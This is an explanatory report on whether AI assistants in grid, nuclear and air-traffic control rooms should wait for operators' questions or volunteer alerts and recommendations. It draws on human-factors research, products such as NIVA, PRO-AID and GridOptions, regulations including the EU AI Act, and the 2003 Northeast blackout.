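# Should a control-room AI assistant wait to be asked or volunteer suggestions?

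## What is the difference between an assistant that waits and one that speaks first?

In a control room, a small team of operators runs a system too large or too dangerous to work by hand, such as a power grid, a nuclear or chemical plant, a railway network or a sector of airspace. Automatic equipment does most of the moment-to-moment work. Developers are now adding AI assistants, programs that read the system's data, forecast where it is heading, diagnose faults and work out possible remedies. An ask-only assistant responds only to the operator's questions and requests. A proactive assistant can also start an exchange itself, with an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. The operator keeps the authority to act in both designs. Both assistants may compute the same forecasts and remedies, so the designs differ only in what reaches the operator and when. How much this difference affects safety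 depends on the operator's job.

### The operator's job

Engineers call the job supervisory control. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, describe it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, usually in a team and often under time pressure. The supervisor is outside the inner control loop, sometimes briefly and sometimes for long stretches. In that loop, a controller holds a turbine's speed or a tank's temperature steady.

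The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", because the system needs only occasional fine tuning in normal running. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at the classic arrangement, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them.

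When something goes wrong, the operator has to notice it, find the cause, choose a remedy, carry it out or order someone else to, and tell everyone affected, such as the field crew, the neighbouring control room and the colleague at the next desk. An assistant adds to the communication the operator has to handle. Its help is most valuable during these few minutes, when the operator has the least attention to spare for writing a question or reading an unsolicited message.

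### One outage, three assistants

Suppose a grid operator is on shift one evening when one of two parallel transmission lines into a city trips, meaning that a protective relay has detected a fault and disconnected it. The power it carried shifts at once to the remaining paths, mostly the second line, which now runs at 88 per cent of its limit. Demand is still rising and will push the line past 100 per cent in 20 minutes. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if this one trips too, the city may lose power. The assistant has a forecast of the overload and a possible remedy, which is to close a switch at a substation and send part of the power along a third route.

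The ask-only assistant has both the forecast and the switching action but displays neither until asked. The ordinary alarm system has already announced the tripped line, and it will sound again when the measured load on the second line crosses the limit at minute 20, although the forecast was ready at minute 0. If the operator asks how heavily the second line will be loaded in half an hour, the assistant shows the forecast. If the operator asks for remedies, it shows the switching action. If the operator asks whether the line is within its limit, a literal answer is yes, which is correct but nearly useless. The operator has to think to ask the right question while fielding calls about the first line.

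An alerting assistant immediately sends a message that the second line will exceed its limit in 20 minutes. An alert is an unrequested message that something needs attention, without advice on what to do. The operator still has to find the remedy or ask for it.

A recommending assistant sends a warning together with an action. For example, it might tell the operator that closing a certain switch would lower the load on the second line to 75 per cent. A recommendation is a specific action proposed to the operator, whether requested or not, so the ask-only assistant can give one too. An operator who receives a recommendation has to check a plan instead of searching for one. If a crew is repairing equipment behind that switch and the assistant's model of the grid doesn't include the repair, the operator has to find the flaw in a plan that looks finished.

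In another design, called critiquing, the system comments only after the operator has stated or begun a plan. In the example, the critiquing assistant would send nothing until the operator started preparing some other switching order, and then it might warn that the order would overload a transformer.

### What can go wrong, and how researchers measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead an operator to make an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the operator never looks at the trend on the second line because no alert has come. It can also lead to a commission error, which means taking a wrong action because the aid advised it, such as closing the switch while the repair crew is working on the line.

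An operator can take silence from a proactive assistant to mean that it found nothing, but an ask-only assistant would be silent even if an overload were five minutes away. An operator who forgets this, perhaps after years with a proactive system, can be falsely reassured by a blank screen. The ask-only design also doesn't rule out omission errors, since an answer can leave out something that matters.

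Researchers divide an operator's response to a proactive system into compliance and reliance. Compliance means responding when the system gives a warning, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms erode compliance, while missed events erode reliance. If the grid assistant is set to warn at a 10 per cent chance of overload, it will miss few overloads but raise many false alarms. At 60 per cent, it will raise few false alarms but miss many overloads. Unless the forecast improves, changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error.

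A designer wants the operator's trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. This is difficult because reliability varies from case to case. A load forecast may be excellent on ordinary evenings but poor just after an outage, when the network is in a configuration that rarely appears in the data behind the forecast. The trust an operator developed on ordinary evenings is then too high when the forecast matters most.

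Trust is also the hardest of these things to measure. Theis and colleagues call it a latent variable, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. Most studies use a questionnaire. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, report typical items that ask operators how high their trust in the system's suggestions is. A high rating doesn't show whether trust is well calibrated unless it is compared with the system's actual reliability. A better test is how often operators accept the advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.

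Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the plant or network is doing and what it will do next. Mancuso and colleagues give the usual breakdown into perception, comprehension and projection. In the example, the operator perceives that the second line stands at 88 per cent, comprehends that it is carrying the lost line's flow, and projects that it will hit the limit in 20 minutes. There are several ways of testing this, and they do not measure quite the same thing:

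- SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators to rate their own awareness. People who have missed something do not know that they have missed it, which is an obvious weakness.
- SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, puts questions to operators while they work and times the answers. Mancuso and colleagues group it with SART as a subjective tool, though an experimenter can score the answers as right or wrong.
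- SACRI, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, comes from nuclear control rooms and quizzes operators on how plant values have been moving.
- Eye-tracking records where operators looked. Whether they understood what they saw is another matter.

Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. The standard measure is the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually after the task. A single rating for a whole scenario combines the quiet periods with the difficult minutes, when interruptions do harm. Body signals can be measured continuously. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) lists brain, heart, eye and skin measurements among the candidates for inferring workload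 in real time.

Mancuso and colleagues examined 25 recent studies of decision support in control rooms that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explainability (how well the operator can see why the system produced its output). Twenty dealt with situation awareness and 12 with trust, but only three covered all three topics. They found that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously, so a claim that operators "trusted" an assistant is worth checking against what the experimenters recorded.

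### Who starts, what reaches the operator, and who may act

Arguments about proactive assistants often conflate three design choices: who starts the exchange, whether it contains data, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and who may act on it. These choices can be combined freely. A smoke detector starts the exchange, conveys little beyond the presence of smoke, and can't put out the fire. A route planner waits for a request and then returns a complete recommendation. The relay that disconnected the first line acted on its own authority without advising anybody. It would also be easy to build a grid assistant that waits until the operator tells it to restore the line, then carries out every switching step itself. That assistant would have far more power than one that interrupts all day but can't operate any equipment.

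Research on other kinds of software supports this. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on chart-based tools for exploring data, where both the user and the software can take the initiative. In 20 of the papers, the software only offered the user a few options. The review stresses that sharing the initiative does not require a high level of automation. Shneiderman (2020) similarly separates how much a system automates from how much control people keep, and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both.

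Other frameworks combine initiative and authority to act in a single scale. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, has five levels. The lowest is a "reactive executor" that carries out single clicks and keystrokes on command, and the highest is a "proactive companion" that monitors the context, anticipates needs and starts helpful actions without instructions. Combining the two may do no harm for an agent that changes desktop wallpaper. In a control room it is a problem, because the scale has no level for a proactive advisory assistant, which watches everything and speaks first but may not operate anything.

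### Ten levels and four stages

The ladder descends from the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about remotely operated underwater machines. Their table ran to three pages, and later writers usually print a condensed list. The table below paraphrases that list and adds a column on initiative.

| Level | What the computer does | Who starts the exchange |
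|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No exchange |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Unstated |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Unstated |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Unstated |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Unstated |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | The computer, before acting |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer, after acting |
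| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The human, after the computer has acted |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The computer, at its own discretion |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | No exchange |

The scale separates telling the human unprompted from telling on request only at levels 7 to 9, where the computer no longer needs permission to act. At level 8, the computer has already acted and tells the human what it did only if asked, so this level does not describe an assistant that waits to be asked for advice. Advisory assistants are at lower levels. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary put the decision support tools then appearing at air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. At those levels, the condensed list does not specify whether the computer offers options on request or unprompted. An assistant that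 proposes the switching action when asked and one that proposes it unasked are therefore both at level 4.

That is a minor fault, since the scale was built for another purpose. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics faulted the levels for not guiding designers, though the original never set out to guide them. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They question how well models of this type predict human performance in complex work, and whether the models offer useful input to design at all.

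*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single ladder with four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. For the grid assistant, these mean collecting the line loads, forecasting the overload, picking the switch and closing it. The stages describe content and authority well. An alerting assistant delivers the results of analysis. A recommending assistant also delivers the result of decision selection, and an advisory system leaves implementation to the operator.

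In the same model, the ask-only assistant also collects the loads, forecasts the overload, can pick the switch on request and leaves implementation to the operator. Its profile can match the recommending assistant's exactly at every stage, even though the recommending assistant interrupts the operator at minute 0 and the ask-only one may stay silent until the line trips. A 1998 National Academies panel on air traffic control did consider requests, and counted flexible information in response to them among the features of highly automated information systems. By that measure, being able to answer questions makes a system more automated, although the ask-only assistant is commonly seen as the modest option.

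### When the assistant's role changes

Each assistant described so far either always waits or always speaks first, but an assistant can also switch between the two. Veyrié and colleagues, who are developing an assistant for air traffic controllers in the CODA project, define the standard terms for changing how work is divided between the human and the system over time. In adaptive automation the system starts the change, in adaptable automation the human does, and in a hybrid either can, within defined constraints.

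On the grid, an adaptable assistant might have a setting that the operator switches from ask-only to alerting at the start of a storm. An adaptive assistant would switch itself, perhaps because several lines had tripped within an hour or because sensors suggested that the operator was overloaded. With the adaptable version, the operator must still foresee when help will be useful, as with an ask-only assistant, but can do so earlier in the shift, at a calmer moment. The adaptive version removes that demand, but the operator must keep track of which mode the assistant is in. If it returns to ask-only without the operator noticing, the operator may wrongly take its silence to mean that it found nothing.

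Adaptive automation can also give the operator more or less say in changes to the division of work. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis from North Carolina State University, compared a computer that suggests these changes with one that mandates them, across all four stages. Mandates were expected to suit information analysis and decision making, while partial human control was expected to work better for acquiring information and implementing actions. The thesis also noted that suggestions add to the operator's work, because the operator must accept or refuse each one.

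## Which assistants are in use or on trial, and what rules govern them?

The AI assistants most widely offered to nuclear plants answer questions about documents. Assistants that volunteer information mostly monitor equipment, and some of the best-described ones have run only in laboratories or as prototypes. Nearly everything known about both kinds comes from the companies and laboratories that built them. Regulators have written rules and guidance on human oversight of such tools, but no general rule on whether an assistant should wait to be asked.

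### Searching documents on request

The clearest example of an assistant that responds only when asked is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. In August 2026 its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced that it was available to North American nuclear plants that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. All three organizations helped develop it.

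NIVA has two working parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from industry documents and cites the source records. These documents include regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events at plants by meaning as well as by keyword, so an engineer who asks about a pump that overheated after maintenance might find a report that describes the same failure in different words. A third part, for troubleshooting, is in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

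These sources are all documents, and NIVA has no access to plant systems, so it couldn't notice a falling water level even if it were designed to interrupt. It is also not specifically a control-room tool. Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), describes it as help for plant operators, but in this industry "operator" often means the company that runs the plant. Atomic Canyon's term is "nuclear professionals", which includes engineers and licensing staff who never sit at a control desk.

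"Fleetwide availability" means that member plants can use NIVA, but not necessarily that they do. Early adopters, including the reactor owner Constellation Energy, piloted it for six months. Atomic Canyon says that users have already benefited from better search. This may well be true, but the claim comes from the product's vendor.

Pacific Gas and Electric announced in late 2024 that it would use Neutron Enterprise, an earlier tool from the same company, at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant. The plant received eight NVIDIA H100 processors to run it, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The software turns scanned pages into text, finds passages relevant to a question, and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Communications of the ACM reported in *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* that the utility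 aims to cut searches from hours to seconds.

NIVA runs on the same platform but covers the industry's shared knowledge. According to World Nuclear News, Neutron connects to a plant's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Neutron doesn't control equipment, but its mistakes could lead staff to operate equipment incorrectly. For example, if a technician asks for the valve positions needed for a test and Neutron returns a procedure that the plant replaced last year, the technician could open the wrong valve.

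### Watching equipment and explaining faults

Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has built an assistant that speaks first. Its diagnostic core is PRO-AID, short for Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis. Enlit World, in *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, and AIwire, in *Argonne Leverages Generative AI to Empower Nuclear Plant Operators* (2024), describe how it works:

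1. Physics-based models calculate how the plant's components should behave in normal conditions.
2. PRO-AID compares live sensor data with that expected behaviour. A mismatch indicates a fault.
3. It works out which faults could explain the mismatches and gives each a probability.
4. A program called a symbolic engine puts the reasoning into a structured form and restricts what the language model can say about it.
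5. The language model explains the fault to the operator in ordinary language. It can also answer the operator's questions about the system and its sensors.

The models help, for example, when one flow sensor in a cooling loop suddenly reads low. If the pump had failed, the pressures and temperatures around the loop should have changed too. If they haven't, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. A conventional low-flow alarm would sound in both cases, and the operator would have to work out whether the pump or the sensor had failed.

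PRO-AID's physics models and automated reasoning find the fault, and a language model puts the finding into words. An error by the language model therefore shouldn't cause the system to miss a fault, but it could mislead the operator, who reads the explanation and not the probabilities behind it. Communications of the ACM blurs the roles of the two parts by describing PRO-AID as a tool that uses generative AI for monitoring and diagnostics. Enlit World repeats Argonne's statement that the symbolic engine eliminates hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model invents. AIwire reports that the researchers were more cautious, warning that the model needs constraints to keep it from giving misleading or incorrect information.

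Argonne's engineers tested the system on real equipment at a facility that tries out components for sodium-cooled reactors. It diagnosed faulty sensors and explained the problem in words. However, the published account covers only one type of fault at a test facility, and sensor faults are probably among the easier ones for a method that compares sensor readings with models. The engineers concluded that the explanations were trustworthy and easy to understand, but that doesn't establish whether operators trust them to the right degree. Argonne declined to tell Communications of the ACM what it plans to do with PRO-AID next or whether it has put safeguards in place.

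Commercial products are closer to daily use. Nuclearn (2026), which makes AI for nuclear plants, launched Equipment AI in July 2026 to help engineers diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. It reads sensor data alongside work orders, operator logs, procedures and design documents. The company argues that most AI tools analyse either sensor data or maintenance records, although the explanation for an alarm may be in a work order from years ago. It says the product is live at several nuclear plants and has improved alarm response times there.

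Here the plant's existing alarm system raises the alert, and the AI helps someone decide whether the alarm matters. Nuclearn's description doesn't make clear whether the diagnosis appears automatically with the alarm or only after an engineer opens the case. The difference would matter a lot to someone with 40 alarms on the screen. Nuclearn also plans a more direct aid for operators. In August 2026 it announced a collaboration with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, and listed AI-assisted operator decision support among the capabilities it intends to build (Nuclearn, 2026).

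Emerson, which sells control systems for power plants, offers the Ovation Virtual Advisor, which recommends actions. *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes it as a digital assistant that works alongside the control system. Operators can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it draws on plant data, system configuration and operating history. Emerson says such systems can suggest likely causes of a problem, recommend corrective actions and guide the operator through troubleshooting step by step. The AI stays outside the control loop, so the operator has to carry out any action.

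Emerson is also adding Ovation AI Agents, which monitor conditions, diagnose problems and guide operators through jobs such as start-up, shutdown and alarm management. A single product family can thus answer questions when asked on one screen and offer unprompted guidance on another. Emerson markets its AI applications for water and wastewater plants as well as power generation. All of this comes from sales material, which supports its claims about faster troubleshooting with general descriptions of what such tools can do, not with results from a named plant.

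### GridOptions and its designers' complaints

The best-documented grid tool is GridOptions, at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision support tools in any transmission operator's control room. It helps operators prevent congestion, which occurs when lines carry more power than their limits allow. Its remedies are changes to the connections inside substations that reroute power. These changes cost very little compared with paying power stations to change their output.

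Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version. It covers nine controllable substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. On the evening before each business day, operators check whether the next day's grid will be safe. The full method for finding remedies has five steps:

1. A fast approximate calculation gives the load on the lines for every permitted arrangement of the substations and every period of the day. It does this with everything in service, and again with any single element out of service.
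2. A filter keeps arrangements that stay within the safety limits, favouring those that do so for a long time.
3. An algorithm links these arrangements into schedules for the whole day. It repeats the search with different weights on the objectives, such as low line loads and little switching.
4. The tool groups similar schedules and picks about 20 to 30 that differ usefully from one another.
5. The simulator that TenneT uses in its operations recalculates the loads for those schedules, and a dashboard displays the results.

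TenneT doesn't run all of this every evening. The calculations could keep operators waiting too long, and a new set of schedules each day would take a lot of effort to understand. In the first deployment, developers run steps 1 to 4 separately on past days and use the results to draw up a fixed shortlist, which they might update once a month after reviewing it with the operators. Each evening the tool tests only that shortlist against the next day's forecast. The method uses load calculations and shortest-path search rather than a neural network, though its developers list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up later.

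It's hard to say whether this tool waits to be asked or volunteers suggestions. It prepares its results without a request but doesn't interrupt operators, who look at the dashboard as part of their evening check. Yellow and red cells show when a plan would exceed warning thresholds, and an operator can then examine the loads hour by hour.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that relatively simple schedules can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent compared with making no changes. They also report an improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but they don't show that comparison, and they leave the analysis of a large set of congested days to a separate article. These results come from the developers' own simulations of the plans' effects on the grid, so they don't show whether operators make better decisions with the tool. Trials such as the user-experience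 evaluation by Viebahn (2025) would need to test that.

The people behind GridOptions have also criticised it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, whose co-authors include Viebahn, credit the tool with giving evidence for and against several options, so that the operator has more to do than accept or reject one recommendation. They say this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the AI. But they also find that:

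- operators can't enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's plans;
- the tool doesn't yet measure how uncertain or robust its results are;
- it doesn't directly support operators' learning, motivation or appropriate trust.

They suggest that the tool could take more initiative by alerting operators when it recommends an action they haven't seen before, or by asking them whether a plan fits what they know about the grid. They would hold back more advanced forms of interaction until the current version has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

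Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, complain that tools like GridOptions offer "only one-way assistance", meaning that an operator who knows why a plan won't work can't tell the tool and get a better one back. Koster makes the same point in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), a master's thesis written with TenneT, and treats how to divide initiative between operator and AI as an unsolved design problem. In a poster, Koster describes the operator as "not involved", which overstates the problem, since operators helped to design the tool and they make the final choice.

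Letting the AI speak first wouldn't make one-way assistance two-way. An assistant that volunteers suggestions but doesn't respond to replies is still one-way, while NIVA never starts a conversation but answers follow-up questions for as long as the user likes. Designers have to decide both who starts the exchange and whether the other side can reply.

### Other grid and railway tools

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a prototype that volunteers suggestions during live operation. The system continuously monitors the grid for exceeded limits and unexpected events, such as the loss of a line. An AI agent then recommends actions and projects their effects on the grid, and the operator makes the final decision. The developers report that recommendations take less than three seconds, while TenneT was willing to wait about an hour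 for its evening planning. They originally trained the agent to control a grid by itself and then placed it inside an advisory system, so it would be an automatic controller if it did not need the operator's approval.

In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to develop and test AI tools for grid operators. The work will take place in PNNL's operating centre with a secure cloud system, according to the laboratory's announcement on AZoM, so the tools are not yet advising operators of a live grid. The partners want to combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics, partly because language models can give false answers. Possible uses include choosing which power lines to shut off during wildfires and keeping power flowing through a hurricane.

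The announcement doesn't specify whether the tools will volunteer suggestions. PNNL researcher Todd Hay wants the tools to sort information for operators without overwhelming them, which would be difficult for a tool that only answers questions. According to the announcement, data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and Hay says that humans can't operate as fast as data centres do. Automatic equipment has to handle changes that fast, because they are over before an operator can read any advice. An assistant can help only before or after them.

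Railways already use comparable tools, but there is little public evidence on when these tools volunteer suggestions and when they wait to be asked. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite the Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, which monitors traffic in real time and provides routing options, and a German dispatching assistant meant to find better routes faster. Traditional systems of this type rely on operations research, a family of mathematical planning methods decades older than current AI. Newer research on teams of learning agents that reroute trains uses simulated networks such as Flatland.

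### Why the products are hard to compare

| System | What starts the exchange | What the system reads | How close it is to live operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA | A user's question | Industry documents | Available to member plants for document work |
| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | A user's question | Regulatory documents and plant records | Installed for document work |
| PRO-AID | A mismatch between sensors and models | Live sensor data | Tested at a laboratory facility |
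| Equipment AI | A plant alarm, or an engineer investigating one | Sensor data and plant records | Live at several plants, according to its vendor |
| Ovation Virtual Advisor | A user's question, and possibly a detected problem | Plant data, configuration and history | Commercial product beside the control system |
| GridOptions | The evening planning routine | Grid models and next-day forecasts | In use for part of the Dutch grid |
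| 2023 grid prototype | A change on the grid | The current state of the grid | Prototype |

Assistants that wait to be asked are mostly for document work, while those that volunteer information are mostly for monitoring. This is because a library of regulations contains no events that would prompt a message, and a fault monitor that waits for someone to ask about faults defeats its purpose.

This makes it unwise to compare the products as if they were two versions of one assistant. If a plant's staff made fewer serious errors with NIVA than with a fault monitor, the cause might be that NIVA waits to be asked. It might also be that NIVA's users have more time, that its answers come with sources to check, or that a wrong answer usually has to pass through several people before it affects a pump. The monitor works with noisy sensors during the worst minutes of a shift. Its false alarms would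 count against proactive design even if its diagnoses were wrong just as often when given only on request.

A fair test would keep the data, the diagnostic method and the operators' task the same and change only whether the assistant volunteers information or waits to be asked. PRO-AID would suit this well because it can both announce a fault and answer questions. Experimenters could have it announce faults to half the operators and wait for the other half to ask. None of the products above has a published test of this kind.

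The clustering isn't inevitable either. Nuclearn combines documents and sensor data in one product, and Emerson combines questions with monitoring. Developers could also make an operating-experience search tool proactive without changing its library, for instance by having it show a past accident report when someone opens a similar work order.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal text on oversight. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI. The entry relevant to control rooms covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't name railways or air traffic control, which have their own safety legislation. A safety component performs a safety function, or is one whose failure endangers people or property. A tool that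 searches old reports would probably fall outside this definition. A system that warns of grid overloads is harder to classify, because operators and protective relays may keep its mistakes from causing a blackout, but operators may also come to depend on its warnings.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 14 can therefore apply to an advisory assistant even when a human makes the final decision.

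Either design could satisfy Article 14, which doesn't specify whether an assistant should wait to be asked. An overseer can check a proactive assistant's warnings against events, but an ask-only assistant could have a faulty forecast for weeks before someone asked the question that exposed it.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers have to prepare in the meantime, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the first step for GridOptions would be a comprehensive risk assessment.

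In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a specific use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. They advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. The principles are not legally binding, and the agencies don't recommend whether an assistant should wait to be asked or volunteer suggestions.

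For security, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that give an AI system standing access to it. A proactive assistant outside the network can still detect a problem in the exported data and warn the operator. This arrangement is safer against intruders, but the warning may have to appear on a separate screen, which gives a busy operator one more to watch.

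The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates AI in plants under rules it wrote before such systems existed. An NRC spokesperson told Communications of the ACM that a plant wanting to use AI in safety-related applications must either seek approval or document why the change would have no more than a minimal effect on events in its safety analysis. At that time, the agency had received no requests to use AI in activities it regulates. The first AI tools, including the document search Diablo Canyon had already announced, were for work where the NRC had the least reason to be involved.

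NRC staff review the operator's screens and controls using *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). Its guidance on computerised operator support covers how these systems present information and advice, and whether operators can understand the basis for it. It sets no general preference between requested and unrequested advice. Because this is guidance for reviewers, a plant can propose another way to meet the underlying regulations. NUREG-0700 has separate guidance on alarms, which are always unrequested, and industry alarm-management standards add their own limits. A reviewer will probably ask whether an assistant's warnings are alarms, even if the vendor calls them "insights".

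In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to a position on initiative. Its 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications sorts systems by how they share work with people:

- Level 1 assists the human. Level 1A supports the person's perception and analysis of information, and level 1B supports decisions and the choice of actions.
- Level 2 is human-AI teaming. At level 2A, cooperation, the AI carries out its part of a predefined division of tasks to help the human reach a goal. At level 2B, collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go.
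- Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the AI has still more authority.

An assistant that suggests a route to an air traffic controller could be at level 1B whether or not the controller asked for the suggestion. In its guidance, EASA expects a level 2B system to recognise when a strategy is poor in a complex situation, argue for a better one, and handle a refusal. A system that waits for questions can't do this, because a controller who thinks the current plan is fine has no reason to ask. The expectation applies only to developers who choose to build a level 2B system.

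## Do operators ask when they need help?

The main weakness of an ask-only assistant is that it can help only operators who ask, and better answers can't fix this. To get help, an operator has to suspect a problem, have time to ask about it, and ask a question whose answer helps with the problem. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. For example, an operator may be worried but too busy to type, or may have time but suspect nothing. No control-room study appears to have measured all three conditions, so the evidence comes from an accident, medicine and online experiments.

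### Suspecting a problem: the blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators relied on alarm software that used sounds and screen signals to alert them when equipment disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14 the software stalled. It had no way to signal its own failure, so the alarms stopped without warning.

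| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No sign that anyone reports it |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm. A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls at 14:32, and the operator dismisses the news |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup | Computer staff get automatic pages but don't tell the operators |
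| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton, also touching a tree, trips for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 15:46 | Only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand might still prevent a blackout, and it may be too late even for that | Staff have begun to realise that the grid is in danger, but nobody cuts demand |
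| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

The alarms had failed, but for most of this time the rest of the computer system generally kept collecting correct measurements. Operators could have checked the state of their lines, though slowly. They didn't check because they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

FirstEnergy's operators held to this belief even when people told them otherwise. AEP called about the line the two companies shared, and two regional grid coordinators called about possible overloads. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called about voltage spikes, and at 15:42 warned that he was close to shutting down his turbine. Investigators found that FirstEnergy's operators used their outdated picture of the grid to discount these reports.

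The closest parallel to an ask-only assistant is contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if one more line or power station failed. In 2003, many control centres ran it only on demand, and FirstEnergy didn't run it routinely. On the day of the blackout that year, FirstEnergy didn't run it after losing a large generating unit at 13:31. It didn't run it after the first line tripped at 15:05 either, partly because its operators didn't know the line had tripped. Investigators later simulated the grid as it stood after 15:05 and found that some further failures would have pushed lines past their emergency limits, which a tool could have computed that day if anyone had run it.

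Something similar happened at MISO, the coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid. MISO's software normally estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst turned off the automatic trigger while fixing an error, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. The software then ran only when someone asked it to, and nobody noticed until about 14:40.

So the blackout is good evidence against a design that depends on the operator's suspicion. But the system that failed was also meant to alert operators without being asked. The operators had learned to expect an alarm when something broke, so the silence misled them. People who had never had alarms might have checked their lines more often. An alarm system that reported its own failure would have addressed the problem more directly than any change to whether the operator or the system starts the exchange.

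The phone calls also complicate the case for proactive assistants. Several callers volunteered correct information in time to be useful, but the operators didn't change their minds. An unrequested message helps only if the operator has some reason to believe it over what the screens show.

### Having time, and asking the right question

The first line failed at 15:05, and about 40 minutes later even drastic action might have come too late. For about 36 of those minutes, the operators didn't know that their alarms weren't working. Once they knew, they considered a full restart of the system but decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart.

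Looking things up had also become slow. With both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. An assistant that needs two or three exchanges to give a useful answer would work poorly in this situation, even for an operator who knows exactly what to ask.

Most people don't know exactly what to ask. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a paper about people who look for health information with chatbots, cites earlier research showing that users often struggle to phrase prompts that produce useful answers. They also have trouble telling whether a prompt worked. The second difficulty is worse for safety, because a grid operator who hears that a line is within its limit gets no hint that they should have asked about the next half hour.

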